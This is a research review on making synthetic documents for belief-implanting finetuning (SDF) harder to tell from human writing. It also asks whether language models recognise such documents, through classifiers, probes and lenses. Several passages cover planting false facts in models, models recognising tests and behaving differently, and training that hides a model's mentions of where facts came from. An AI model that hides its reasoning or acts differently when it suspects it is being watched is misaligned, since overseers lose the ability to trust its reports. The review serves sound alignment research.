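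A small pool of human examples causes repetition. If a developer generates 40,000 documents with three examples each from a pool of 200, every example appears in about 600 prompts. A phrase that the model copies one time in ten then turns up in about 60 documents. If the articles in the pool are recent, some may also be machine-written. Examples may also help only a little, since they only slightly reduced the distance from human writing for most of the models that Nieth and colleagues tested.

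### The Computational Turing Test

*Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language* (Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues, 2025) compares using real examples with several other methods on a single task. The team collected replies people had posted on X, Bluesky and Reddit's politics forum. Nine open models then each wrote a one-sentence reply to the same message in the same user's style. The team used 20 replies each from 250 users on X and 492 on Reddit. The 59 "users" from Bluesky are clusters of similar accounts.

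Four of the nine models were base models: Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B, Mistral 7B and Apertus 8B. The other five, all with 8 billion parameters or fewer, had been tuned further.

This Turing test uses classifiers instead of human judges. For each model and method, the team trained one based on BERT, a small language model, on equal numbers of human and machine replies, then tested it on replies it had not seen. If the imitation were perfect, the classifier would be right 50% of the time. The team also measured how close each machine reply was in meaning to the user's real reply, using the cosine similarity of their embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning). Counts of features such as word length, emojis and rudeness helped show what made the machine replies detectable.

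The comparison began with a method that researchers often use in social simulations, in which the prompt includes a persona. GPT-4o writes this description of the user's interests and style from the user's earlier replies. With this prompt, the classifier's accuracy was at least 85% for every model on every platform. The base models came closest to people, and the 70B Llama did no better than the smaller ones. Replies on X were the easiest to imitate.

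The persona itself contributed little, as the team found by comparing it with a plain request for a reply. They then added three more methods, one on top of another:

| Addition | What the model received | Effect on the classifier's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Persona | A description of the user | None, or a slight rise |
| Style examples | Ten of the user's earlier replies | Down 2 to 6 points |
| Retrieved context | Earlier posts by the user on similar subjects | Down 2 to 10 points |
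| Fine-tuning | Further training on all the training replies | Mixed, with large rises for some models |

The two additions that consistently helped both consist of the user's own writing, whereas the persona only describes it. This is a reason to doubt the standard SDF recipe, which gives the generating model the name of a genre and perhaps a few words about register. But the team always added the methods in the same order, so the figures don't show each method's separate effect.

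With the best combination for each model, the classifier's accuracy usually fell by about 10 points, and by as much as 20 in a few cases. It was still right about 75% to 85% of the time on the base models. Even at 75%, a majority vote over 21 independent replies would be right more than 99% of the time.

The better prompts also made average word length the strongest clue on all three platforms, including X, where hashtags and emojis had been among the strongest. Differences in rudeness and some differences in emotional vocabulary persisted. So a developer who corrects only the obvious features of a genre may leave subtler mismatches in place.

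Some of the classifier's success may come from differences in length rather than style. The prompts asked for one sentence, while the human replies could be any length, and word count was a strong clue on Bluesky and Reddit. But the team apparently chose each model's best combination using the same accuracy scores it reports, which would make the methods look slightly better than they are.

### Fine-tuning on real texts

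To fine-tune a generator, a developer needs a few hundred to a few thousand real documents and a short description of each. Another model can write the descriptions. The generator learns to produce each document from its description. After training, the developer supplies descriptions of documents that don't exist, and the generator writes them. The prompt no longer needs examples, which saves tokens when generating a large corpus.

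Fine-tuning brought GPT-4o's tweets much closer to human ones in the experiment by Dawkins and colleagues, but Pagan and colleagues found no consistent benefit. The results are compatible because Dawkins and colleagues compared a fine-tuned model with one given no examples, while Pagan and colleagues fine-tuned models whose prompts already contained the user's replies and related posts. Fine-tuning also helped the instruction-tuned models more than the base models, because base models have less of an assistant's style to unlearn. Some base models became easier to detect.

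A fine-tuned generator can also overcorrect, as GPT-4o did with hashtags, or repeat the most common habit in its training texts, as in the synthetic meetings where everyone said "Exactly". If it is trained on a few texts for many passes, it may reproduce them.

### Choosing among several drafts

In the next stage, each model wrote 20 replies to each message, and the team tried two programs for choosing one. The first kept the reply closest in meaning to the user's real reply. The second kept the reply that a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, rated most likely to be human. The team trained this classifier on countable features of other users' replies.

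Choosing the most human-like reply typically lowered the BERT classifier's accuracy by another 5 to 10 points, and by more than 15 in some cases for Apertus, but never brought it down to 50%. Qwen gained very little, probably because its 20 replies were too similar. For example, if each reply independently had a 10% chance of passing as human (an invented figure), at least one of 20 would pass 88% of the time, but if all 20 were near copies, the chance would stay close to 10%.

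The table shows the median similarity in meaning to the real replies:

| | Bluesky | X | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona prompt, no selection | 0.36 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| Best combination, reply closest in meaning | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| Best combination, most human-like reply | 0.32 | 0.17 | 0.19 |

Pagan and colleagues conclude that sounding human and matching what a human meant are competing goals. Some evidence supports this even without selection, since the prompts that made replies harder to detect also made them slightly less similar to the real ones.

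The selection results, however, fit the weaker conclusion that being human-like and having the right meaning are almost unrelated in these replies. The two programs picked the same reply 5% to 10% of the time, and two unrelated rules would agree 5% of the time. If human-like replies tended to have the wrong meaning, the programs should have agreed less than 5% of the time. A program that selects for one quality would therefore give up the chance to select for the other.

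Similarity to one real reply is also a strict measure of content. Two people who answer the same post may say different things, and the team doesn't report how similar their replies would be. In SDF, a document has to agree with its universe context, and many different documents can do that. A developer could discard the drafts that contradict the context and then keep the most human-like of the rest. If half of the 20 drafts were accurate, the chance that at least one passed as human would fall from 88% to 65%, again assuming each draft has a 10% chance.

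Slocum and colleagues paid about $80 to generate 40,000 documents, so writing 20 drafts of each to select from could cost up to $1,600 per fact.

### A base model drafts, a tuned model refines

Base models come closest to human style but follow instructions poorly, so a developer can have a base model write the draft and an instruction-tuned model correct it. BARE (2025), a method for generating training data, works this way.

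The base model's prompt has to look like the beginning of the document. For the thread about Harrow Lane bridge, the prompt might be a forum page with a board name, a date, a few older threads and a new title, "harrow lane shut again", followed by a username. The base model then writes the post. The tuned model gets this post and the universe context, and corrects only what contradicts the context.

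*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) includes a prompt of this kind, which was used to generate stories about well-behaved AI systems. The prompt starts with Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which describes how the model should think and act, followed by a statement that Anthropic asked Claude for stories about superintelligent AI, and then a title. The base model then writes the story. This works as an instruction to a base model, but it also presents Claude as the author, so a base model that continued the prompt faithfully would write like an AI system. The prompt would have to look like a magazine page to produce a story like those in a magazine.

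Base models have their own failures. They repeat themselves, wander off the subject and leave out the fact the document is meant to convey, so developers have to throw away many drafts.

The refining step may also undo the benefit, since models tend to change a text's style even when told to make minimal edits. One safeguard is to have the tuned model return a list of replacements instead of a new text. A program can then apply the replacements, rejecting any list that would change more than, say, 5% of the words. The experiments by Pagan and colleagues support drafting with a base model but didn't include a refining step.

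### Critique and revision in SDF

Wang and colleagues added a critique-and-revise loop to SDF to make documents more realistic and more consistent with the universe context. In this loop, a model is given each draft, the universe context and a list of things to look for, and rewrites the draft.

In April 2025, they reported that revision greatly strengthened the trained model's belief, and that the model believed some facts only when the documents had been revised. On 20 June, they added a correction explaining that, because of a bug, the model that wrote the first drafts had never received the universe context. The drafts were therefore unusually poor and sometimes inconsistent with the fictional world, but the revising model did have the context and could fix them. With the bug fixed, revision brought only "a more modest benefit".

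The original comparison therefore changed two things at once. The revised documents had gone through a second round of writing, and only their writer knew what was supposed to be true. A fair test of revision gives both models the same information.

Slocum and colleagues later compared documents after zero, one and two rounds of revision. One round improved the documents and strengthened the belief of the model trained on them. A second round left belief unchanged or slightly weaker.

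The effect on realism depends on the judge. Slocum and colleagues asked three kinds of model how synthetic the documents looked after successive rounds:

| Judge | Effect of revision on how the documents looked |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | More synthetic |
| Llama 3.3 70B, before training on the documents | Little change |
| Llama models already trained on the documents | Slightly more realistic |

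The reviser was instructed to remove obvious signs of machine writing, such as unfilled placeholders. A reviser can remove every placeholder and still make the document look more synthetic, because it replaces some of the original sentences with its own. The trained Llama models were poor judges of realism because they had just learned from thousands of documents like the ones they were rating.

Wang and colleagues had seen the same pattern earlier, when models rated the revised documents as more consistent with the universe context but less realistic. They suggested that the stronger belief came mainly from consistency. A revision loop can therefore be useful in SDF even if it doesn't make the documents more like their genre, but a developer who wants realism can't treat stronger belief as evidence of it.

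### Anthropic's documents about the constitution

A pipeline that Anthropic used for its own models goes further than the standard recipe in some ways, but gives up on part of the problem. Kutasov and colleagues wanted documents that discuss Claude's constitution or show AI systems acting on it, in the formats of ordinary internet text. Their procedure has five layers:

1. Claude lists about a hundred types of document, such as blog posts and podcast transcripts.
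2. It splits each type into subtypes, for example a French podcast known for its scepticism about AI progress. This produces several thousand subtypes.
3. It drafts documents for each subtype, often several in the same session so that later ones can differ from earlier ones.
4. A new instance of Claude lists each document's problems and rewrites it.
5. A model scores the result for consistency with the constitution, and a filter removes low scores.

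The general instructions address several ways in which synthetic text is too clean. They call for a range of tones, including criticism of the constitution, and allow documents that are off topic or fragments of something longer. They also forbid placeholders and seven overused names, including Chen and Sarah. They recommend "unique and memorable" names instead, which risks making unusual names such as Hemlock too common in the corpus.

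To avoid false anchoring details, the instructions forbid documents from citing anyone with credentials, naming the people they invent, linking to websites or giving unnecessary dates, because any of these could contradict the real world. This is sensible for a company that doesn't want to teach its model false facts. It suits a blog post or a short story, but a news report without a date or a named source lacks the conventions of its genre, as does a research paper without citations.

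The rewriting step doesn't aim to match the genre either. Claude's instructions are to concentrate on alignment with the constitution, avoid dwelling on format or framing, and produce documents that read as if "written by a model that has internalized the constitution". Most blog posts and podcasts about AI come from people, so the last instruction makes the style less like that of the documents Claude is meant to imitate. The final score again measures consistency with the constitution, and no step in the published procedure compares the output with real documents.

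The same team said more about imitating people when it wrote a separate set of conversations in which users ask Claude for advice on ethical dilemmas. In its guidance to the rewriting model, the team criticises the users' messages for opening with "Hi there", giving the user's name, explaining too much and being too well organised. These are good observations, but the rewriting only partly worked. In the one conversation the team prints, which it chose at random, the user skips the greeting and the name but still sets out a job title, the current rule, the 2019 accident behind it and a recent attack in four tidy paragraphs that end with a clear question.

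Without the rewriting of users' messages, the trained model's rate of misaligned actions was 2%, within the margin of error of the full procedure's result. Leaving out the rewriting of Claude's answers raised the rate to 19%. The experiment measured the model's conduct in ethical dilemmas and did not test whether the rewritten messages looked more human.

### A dataset of invented events

A dataset for studying memory shows how hard it is to invent details that aren't stock ones. Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025), in *A Fictional Q&A Dataset for Studying Memorization and Knowledge Acquisition*, needed documents that look like web text but describe events no model could already know about. GPT-4o did the writing in four steps:

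1. It wrote a short premise for each event. To prevent repetition, the prompt supplied a year and some unusual words to include.
2. It expanded the premise into a sheet of people, places and other details.
3. From each sheet, it wrote news articles, social media feeds, encyclopedia entries, corporate documents and blog posts.
4. It wrote questions and answers about each document.

The detailed sheet serves the same purpose as a universe context. The team also steered the events away from science fiction, which had dominated an earlier dataset of this kind.

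GPT-4o then tried to answer every question without seeing the document. The team dropped exact duplicates and the questions GPT-4o answered correctly. This left only 3,036 of the original 7,500, so about 60% of the questions about supposedly unique events were either duplicates or guessable. Some questions may have given away their own answers. GPT-4o could presumably guess others because it would have invented the same details itself.

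A developer could turn this filter into a test for over-clean text by having a model guess the details of synthetic and real news from their headlines. If it can guess far more of the synthetic details, the synthetic documents are too predictable. Given only the headline of the first, vague report about Harrow Lane bridge, a model might well guess that an engineer calls for regular inspections, but it would be very unlikely to guess that a member of the repair crew had kept a copy of the 2019 report. A different model from the one that wrote the documents should do the guessing. Kirchenbauer and colleagues used GPT-4o to write the documents, answer the questions and mark the answers, so their filter removes what GPT-4o can guess, and another model might guess more.

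The dataset had a second problem. Models trained on some of the documents also got better at predicting others and at answering the questions, but some results suggested that they had learned what such documents are usually like, and not only the facts in them. Researchers can therefore mistake learned regularities in a synthetic corpus for knowledge of its facts.

A generator fine-tuned on a small set of real texts may memorise passages from them. In the training runs by Kirchenbauer and colleagues, fictional documents made up only 5% of the mix and ordinary web text the rest, yet the models still quickly memorised passages word for word as the documents were repeated.

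### Why a critic can make a corpus worse

When the same model writes and criticises a document, its criticism is likely to favour its own writing habits. A neat final paragraph is good writing by an assistant's standards, which give the model no reason to remove one from a news report. It may even add one if the draft has none.

Small preferences of this kind make a corpus more uniform, even when each choice is defensible for the single document. Suppose that 60% of drafts open with the same stock phrase, and that a critic compares two independent drafts of each document and always chooses one with the phrase if it can. Only 16% of pairs lack the phrase in both drafts, so the share of documents that open with it rises to 84%.

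A critic model may be able to recognise machine writing when asked. Claude Sonnet 4 rated the revised SDF documents as more synthetic, although most of them came from a model in its own family. But a rewriting model also has to write in another style, which is a different task.

Telling the critic to look for excessive neatness can cause the opposite fault. Take the over-clean post, "Harrow Lane bridge is closed again. Does anyone know whether the number 14 bus still crosses it?" A critic that asks for more realism might get this back:

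- "ugh cant beleive harrow lane bridge is closed AGAIN lol 😩 does anyone no if teh number 14 bus still crosses it?? asking for my mum haha"

The post has too many errors, and they are the stock ones people use to mock careless typing. The deeper fault is that it still explains that Harrow Lane is a bridge and the 14 is a bus, which nobody on a local forum needs to be told.

A correction repeated across a corpus can be easier to detect than the original fault. Suppose again that 40% of real posts contain a typo and that posts are independent. The chance that twenty real posts have no typos is about 1 in 27,000, while the chance that all twenty have one is about 1 in 91 million. A critic that adds a typo to every post therefore makes the set look even less like real posts than it did with no typos. Kamoi and colleagues saw a similar exaggeration when they gave GPT-4.1 a list of disorderly behaviours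 and it filled the conversations with them.

More rounds of self-review don't necessarily help, because a critic that must list faults will usually find some. In experiments by Liao and colleagues, three rounds made research paper paragraphs two to three times as long.

Targets taken from real documents can keep a critic from overdoing its edits. For each synthetic post, a program can draw a real post at random and give the critic that post's length, number of typos and number of links as targets. If the real post has no typos, the critic adds none. Drawing whole accounts instead of single posts would also reproduce the difference between careful and careless members.

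A second remedy is to give the critic counts from the whole corpus so that it can catch repeated wording. One example is expressions of surprise, which Slocum and colleagues advise developers to keep out of synthetic documents.

### Testing a method fairly

A developer who revises documents until a critic approves has shown only that the critic approves. A sound test uses real documents that played no part in the generation, and a judge that works differently from the critic:

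1. Collect real documents that people certainly wrote, and divide them into three sets by author or outlet. Use one set for examples and fine-tuning and another to adjust the critic or selector. Leave the last set untouched until the end.
2. Write a brief description of each document in the last set, with its subject, outlet and length. Have every method under comparison produce a counterpart from the description.
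3. For each method, train a new classifier on some of the real documents and their counterparts, and test it on the rest. Keep all documents about one event on the same side of the split, so that the classifier can't succeed by remembering the event.
4. Train the same kind of classifier to separate two random halves of the real documents. It should be right about half the time. If it does much better, something is wrong with the test.
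5. Repeat the test with batches of twenty or more documents, and count the names, openings and phrases that recur.
6. Check separately whether each document agrees with its universe context.

Pagan and colleagues met one of these conditions by choosing replies with a random forest and judging them with BERT. The random forest used a list of countable features, while BERT used the text itself, so the further drop of 5 to 10 points in BERT's accuracy is better evidence than a drop in the random forest's accuracy would have been. Kirchenbauer and colleagues published their dataset with splits that hold out either a third of the events or one of the five kinds of document. Holding out a kind of document can show whether a classifier has learned only the patterns of machine-written news or patterns that the model produces in every genre.

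The test needs a fair number of documents. With 1,000 documents, an accuracy near 50% has a margin of error of about 3 points, and a fall from 80% to 75% between two methods would probably not be due to chance. With 100 documents, the margin is about 10 points, and the same fall could easily be due to chance.

Experienced human readers should also judge a sample, because every classifier in the test could miss the same thing. They should see the real and synthetic documents in random order and say whether a machine wrote each one and whether it is a believable example of its genre.

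## Whether language models recognise synthetic documents

A language model could recognise a synthetic document in three senses. It could answer correctly when asked whether a machine wrote the text. It could identify the text as synthetic without being asked, while processing it for another purpose. Or it could distinguish synthetic from human-written text during training, when it only predicts the next token. Success in one sense doesn't imply success in the others, and most of the direct evidence is about the first.

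### Ratings of SDF documents

Slocum and colleagues showed Llama 3.3 70B a sample of 40 synthetic documents on each topic, before it had trained on any of them, and asked how machine-written they looked. The model rated the documents on most topics as highly synthetic, often nearly as synthetic as versions that opened with a warning that the document was fake.

The team then asked the models it had trained on those documents the same question. These models rated the documents on their own topic as more realistic than the original Llama had. For some of the more plausible false facts, such as a wrong result for the 2022 Kansas vote on abortion, they even rated the synthetic documents as more realistic than web text from C4.

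Training may have stopped the models from treating the false claims as a fault, or it may have made the style familiar to them. Sutradhar and Roger found a related effect when they had models complete the sentence "Is *e* real or fictional? It is", where *e* was one of 24 real things or 24 fictional ones, such as Hogwarts or the invented Ondari River. They scored each model by subtracting its average probability of "real" for the fictional things from its average for the real ones, so a model that separates the two groups perfectly scores 1. Models trained with ordinary SDF lost much of the original model's ability to separate them. A trained model's assessment of its own training documents is therefore poor evidence about those documents.

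C4 is also an imperfect comparison, because its pages differ from the synthetic documents in genre and subject. Comparing the synthetic documents with real news reports and papers on the same subjects would show more clearly how much of a high rating comes from machine authorship.

### Newer models that rarely answer "AI"

A model's verdict depends on how well it distinguishes human text from machine text and on how readily it labels a text "AI". Suppose a model scores every human text 2 out of 10 for machine-likeness and every machine text 4, but applies the label only to scores above 5. Its scores separate the two groups perfectly, yet it labels none of the machine texts "AI".

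*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) describes a pilot study in which newer models behaved somewhat like this. Students on a German psychology course wrote short chat messages, and GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 wrote counterparts on the same subjects. For some of the counterparts, the models also received other messages by the same student, and revised their drafts after students pointed out what still sounded artificial. Four commercial models judged the messages, using five versions of the prompt.

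With every prompt, each judge labelled at most 16% of the machine messages as AI. The two models that wrote the messages flagged at most 7% and 14% of their own. The judges also rated their confidence, and these ratings were more informative than their verdicts. The table shows the AUC, which is how often a judge rated a random machine message as more machine-like than a random human one. Guessing gives 50%.

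| Judge | AUC across the five prompts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69–90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63–76% |
| GPT-5.4 | 53–73% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 20–34% |

Human participants in a separate experiment scored 82%. Claude Opus 4.6 scored higher with its best prompt, so a lower threshold for labelling a message "AI" would have made it a useful detector. No threshold would help GPT-5.4 mini, because it tended to rate the human messages as more machine-like than the AI ones.

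These results don't show that Llama 3.3 is a better judge than its successors, because the tasks differed. Llama gave ratings rather than verdicts, and the documents it rated were about 500 tokens long, many of them with implausible claims. The chat messages were one to four sentences long and had been through several rounds of disguise.

The wording of the question also affects the answers. In his main experiments, Laubrock told open models that either 20% or 80% of the texts came from an AI. This raises the stated odds from 1:4 to 4:1, which should multiply the odds of answering "AI" by 16. Most of the instruction-tuned models changed their answers by more than that. A question that hints at fabrication may therefore produce high ratings by itself.

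The judges in this pilot study are well behind the leading models of late 2026, and Llama 3.3, which gave the main ratings of SDF documents, is much older. The larger judges scored higher, which suggests that today's models may separate such texts better, but it does not suggest that they would more readily say that a text is synthetic.

### A forced choice, genre by genre

Abbas avoided the threshold problem by telling GPT-4o that exactly one of two continuations of a text was written by a human and making it choose between them. Besides podcasts, he tested five other genres, with 100 texts in each and machine-written continuations by GPT-4o and Llama 70B.

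The program he compared it with uses style embeddings, which represent a text's style more than its subject. Their developers trained them on Reddit posts, so that two posts by one author on different subjects get more similar embeddings than posts by two authors in the same conversation. The program picks the continuation whose style is closer to the opening's.

| Genre | GPT-4o's text: judge | GPT-4o's text: program | Llama's text: judge | Llama's text: program |
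|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fiction | 96% | 70% | 100% | 67% |
| Academic articles | 73% | 55% | 87% | 55% |
| News | 67% | 84% | 85% | 88% |
| Blogs | 69% | 85% | 95% | 85% |
| Film and TV scripts | 68% | 95% | 91% | 88% |
| Podcasts | 33% | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| All | 68% | 82% | 85% | 81% |

The judge was better on fiction and academic articles, and the program was much better on recorded speech. The differences for Llama's news and scripts are too small to interpret with 100 texts per genre. The program has the advantage of comparing each continuation with 500 words by the real author, which a reader of synthetic documents would not have.

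GPT-4o was worse at detecting its own text than Llama's. The program detected both equally well, which suggests that GPT-4o's text isn't harder to spot in general. This supports Abbas's suggestion that GPT-4o misclassifies its own writing as human, which is a particular problem when the same model writes and checks a synthetic corpus.

In one podcast about performance and technology, the speaker continues, "There's a lot of dancers very interested in getting good at this". GPT-4o's version begins "In the circles of performers and educators alike", and the judge mistook it for the real continuation. Abbas thinks the judge made this mistake because the human continuation keeps the register of speech. He credits the judge's success on one academic text to conventions such as citations and carefully defined terms. Both explanations are plausible, but each is based on a single example, and he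 didn't test them by changing the texts.

### Which cues the judges use

A model can recognise a synthetic document by its genre conventions, a general machine style, implausible content or leftover placeholders. SDF documents provide indirect evidence about which of these cues matter. Placeholders can't be the main cue for Llama 3.3, since revisions meant to remove them barely changed its ratings. Content probably matters, because ratings varied by topic even though all the documents were produced by the same procedure. But topic also affects which genres a model writes in, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of content.

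Aperstein and Apartsin (2026), in *A Controlled Synthetic Benchmark for Educational Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis*, come closer to separating the cues. They generated student course reviews and used GPT-5.4 to judge realism. The model flagged 97.5% of whole synthetic reviews as machine-written, but only 37% of single synthetic sentences and 19% of reassembled real text.

The result doesn't show that the judge relied on the structure of the whole review, because longer texts also contain more evidence. If each sentence independently had a 37% chance of looking artificial, and the judge flagged every review with at least one such sentence, it would flag 97.5% of eight-sentence reviews (1 − 0.63⁸). A judge that ignored structure altogether could therefore have produced this result. The result also doesn't separate genre conventions from machine style.

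A direct test would change one cue at a time. A researcher could take 100 news reports from before ChatGPT and make every combination of four changes to each:

| Cue | Change to a report about Harrow Lane bridge |
|---|---|
| Genre conventions | An editor removes the dateline and the attributions and adds an abstract |
| Machine style | A model rewords each sentence but keeps the facts and the layout |
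| Implausible content | An editor replaces the cause of the cracks with the claim that concrete shrinks when people talk near it |
| Placeholder | An editor replaces the spokeswoman's name with "[Name here]" |

This gives 16 versions of each report, or 1,600 documents. People should make three of the changes, because a model that added a false claim would also add its own style. For each cue, the researcher would compare ratings of the 800 documents that have the change with ratings of the 800 that don't. The design also shows whether cues interact, for example if a judge accepts a strange claim in human prose but not in machine prose. Repeating it with threads and papers would show whether the importance of each cue depends on the genre.

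### Reading without a question

When a language model processes a text, each of its layers computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Researchers can train a linear probe, a simple classifier, to predict from these activations whether a machine wrote the text. Training the probe doesn't change the model, which needs no instruction to look for machine writing.

Quaremba, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text*, trained linear probes on activations from Llama 3 8B. They took the activations at each text's last token, reduced the 4,096 numbers in each layer to 100, trained one probe per layer, and averaged the probes' scores. With only 10 to 100 labelled examples, the probes came close to their best performance.

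They also trained the probes on one genre and tested them on another:

| Genre of the test texts | AUC, probes trained on other genres | AUC, RoBERTa trained on other genres |
|---|---|---|
| Academic text | 98% | 91% |
| Reddit | 98% | 87% |
| Yelp reviews | 99% | 85% |
| News | 94% | 78% |

A probe trained only on Yelp reviews can't have learned the conventions of other genres, such as the dateline in a news report, so its success on those genres suggests that it detects a general machine style. The same probes gave higher scores to human texts that a model had edited more heavily, although they were trained only with the labels "human" and "machine".

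The activations for machine texts also varied in fewer independent ways, which fits the finding that machine-written collections are often too uniform. *SV-Detect* (2026) describes a similar method that averages the activations over all the tokens in a text instead of using those of the last token.

The probe's success doesn't show that the model notices machine writing whenever it reads some. The probe learns from labelled examples, and it may find information that the model never uses. Almost any detailed record of a text would contain this information. In Laubrock's main experiments, classifiers that saw only short sequences of words also separated human and machine texts well. Quaremba and colleagues warn that their results don't establish a universal signal of machine authorship, or show that the signal has any effect in the model.

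Laubrock compared what probes could read from a model with what the same model answered. He studied six open base models of 4 to 12 billion parameters and their instruction-tuned versions. The texts, all in German, were the chat messages (cut to 25 words), segments from a local newspaper and summaries of textbook chapters. The probes separated human and machine texts well, but the models' answers did not, and often ranked the texts the wrong way round.

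He measured this with a sensitivity score from psychology:

$$d'=\sqrt{2}\;z(\mathrm{AUC})$$

Here *z* converts a probability into a position on the standard normal curve. An AUC of 50% gives a *d′* of 0, an AUC of 76% gives about 1, and an AUC below 50% gives a negative value. Instruction tuning lowered *d′* by 0.34 on average, which would take a model from ranking 50% of pairs correctly, the level of guessing, to only about 40%.

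Laubrock traced the change in two model families by swapping activations between base and tuned versions. From the middle layers onward, the change was in how the models processed the question after the text, and no longer in how they represented the text. Tuning doesn't always harm such judgements. Several base models answered poorly when he asked whether negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" were true, and tuning fixed this.

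He also tried to teach a base model the skill by adding about 2,000 correctly labelled judgements of news texts to its tuning data. The model got better at judging newspaper segments and textbook summaries, but it ranked the chat messages the wrong way round. A probe trained on news made the same mistake. Some feature that marks machine writing in the news texts must therefore have been more typical of people in the chats. Transfer was good in the experiments with Llama 3 8B, and the difference may be due to the chat messages being short and heavily disguised. A developer can't assume that a model that recognises fabricated news will also recognise fabricated threads.

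Models may detect false content more readily than machine authorship. Sutradhar and Roger used a Jacobian lens, which translates activations in a model's middle layers into words. They gave Qwen3 8B a false fact in the prompt and measured how strongly words such as *false*, *wrong* and *mistaken* appeared. The signal was much stronger than for a prompt with no fact, and it was already present at the end of the false fact, before the model began its answer.

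This is better evidence than a probe's success that the model notices falsehoods without being asked, because nobody trained the lens to separate true from false statements. But the result concerns falsity, so a factually accurate synthetic document might not produce the signal. The result also comes from a small model.

A model might also say that a document looks fabricated while doing another task. Such a remark would be strong evidence that the model had noticed, but silence is weak evidence that it had not. Sutradhar and Roger, for example, rewarded one model for using false facts without mentioning that they came from the prompt, and it then mentioned the prompt less often. They warn that training against such mentions makes their frequency a less trustworthy sign of belief.

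### The comparison with recognising tests

A similar problem arises in safety testing, where a model that recognises the test might behave better than it would in real use. Here, too, a model can hold information that it doesn't express. Laubrock cites a study by Heidari and colleagues of one model at its published stages of training. They found that the base model already had a representation of whether it was being tested, and that supervised fine-tuning strengthened it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a model trained on synthetic documents so that researchers can study unspoken awareness of tests.

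The comparison with test recognition supports looking at activations as well as answers, but it has limits. A model recognises a test by working out the purpose of a conversation, and a synthetic document by working out where the text came from. A test may consist entirely of human writing, and a user may paste machine writing into an ordinary conversation. A model can also change its answer when it recognises a test, but it has no such choice when it trains on a document. Evidence that models behave differently in tests therefore doesn't show that they learn differently from documents they recognise as synthetic.

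### During training

Distinguishing machine text from human text helps a model predict the next token during training. Suppose half the documents are machine-written, and a certain phrase comes next in 10% of those but only 1% of the human ones. A model that can't tell them apart does best by always giving the phrase a probability of 5.5%, whereas one that can tell them apart predicts both kinds better by giving 10% or 1% as appropriate. A capable model therefore probably registers the difference in this limited sense, although it need not form anything like the judgement "this document is fake".

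Slocum and colleagues opened every synthetic document in their experiments with a fixed tag. This made the trained model less likely to bring up the false fact in conversations, where the tag was absent. The model had evidently learned to treat tagged text as a separate kind, which is some evidence that language models recognise synthetic documents. But a fixed tag is much easier to learn than a style. Some developers leave the tag out, as in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, so their models would have to recognise synthetic documents by their style and content.

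Slocum and colleagues also looked for traces of synthetic origin in the facts a model had learned. They used synthetic documents to teach 20 false facts and 20 true ones to Llama 3.1 8B, and included another 20 facts that it had not been taught this way. They trained probes to separate true from false statements, testing each probe on a fact left out of its training. A probe that relied only on a fact's synthetic origin would misclassify the 20 true facts taught through synthetic documents.

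These probes detected most of the false facts, but not the most plausible ones, such as invented recent events. The team then repeated the test without the 20 taught true facts, so that a probe could succeed by recognising synthetic origin alone. The probe now detected more of the false claims about events before the model's knowledge cutoff, but still classified claims about later events as ordinary knowledge. This suggests that what a model learns from synthetic documents can carry detectable traces of their origin, separate from whether it is true.

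One of the probes responded partly to features for hypothetical scenarios and for how normal a text is. The documents contain many expressions of surprise, which may explain the response to normality. The generating model's habits could leave such a trace even if the model being trained never recognised the documents as synthetic, and Slocum and colleagues caution that the trace doesn't necessarily indicate disbelief.

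When asked directly, the trained models gave no sign of recognising their training documents as fabricated. The team told them that they had recently been trained on false information and asked what it was. Without the tag and the web texts, the models sometimes named the right subject, but they did so about as often when asked about recent *true* information. Training had probably made them likely to mention the subject without marking it as false.

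Readings with the Jacobian lens point the same way. In models that Sutradhar and Roger had trained with ordinary SDF, the lens still showed signs of falsity for other false facts, but not for the one in the training documents. The results for the other facts show that the lens still worked after training. If the models detected anything suspicious about the documents during training, it left no sign of falsity on the fact itself.

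All these measurements come after training. A more direct test would be to save copies of a model at intervals during SDF without a tag. Each copy would be given the openings of human-written and machine-written articles about baking, matched for subject, to measure how strongly it predicts the false 450°F after each. If the prediction became much stronger after the machine-written openings than after the human-written ones, the model would have associated the claim with a style of writing. If it were equally strong after both, the model would have learned the claim as it learns from any other text, whether or not it could tell that a machine had written the documents.

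## Whether recognising a document as synthetic changes what a model learns from it

If language models learned less from text that looks fabricated, developers would have a strong reason to make synthetic documents realistic. In small artificial experiments, models can learn to rely more on one kind of text than another. In synthetic document finetuning (SDF), however, models have mostly still treated documents' claims as true after training, even when the documents were explicitly labelled as false.

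### Learning which source to rely on

A Wikipedia article usually helps a model predict other text more than a post on the message board 4chan does, so a model that learned more from Wikipedia would predict the rest of its training data better. Krasheninnikov et al. (2023) tested whether ordinary training can teach a model to learn more from the more useful source, in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*.

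The team gave famous people random strings as aliases and fine-tuned Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, on two kinds of text. Definitions say who an alias stands for. Questions and answers give facts about the person but use only the alias. Every definition opens with one of two tags, which are also random strings, so neither meant anything to the model at the start. The table calls them A and B and simplifies the wording:

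| Stage | Definition | Question and answer in the training data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A: xyz is Cleopatra | "What did xyz do?" "Queen" (fits Cleopatra) |
| 1 | B: abc is Socrates | "Where did abc live?" "UK" (doesn't fit Socrates) |
| 2 | A: bgn is Darwin | None |
| 2 | B: qwe is Curie | None |

In the first stage, about 1,000 definitions with tag A agreed with the answers, and about 1,000 with tag B contradicted them. In the second stage, the model trained only on new definitions, about 320 with each tag. This stage did not reward it for treating the tags differently, and it learned to predict both sets of definitions equally well. The team then asked it questions about the new people, such as what bgn did.

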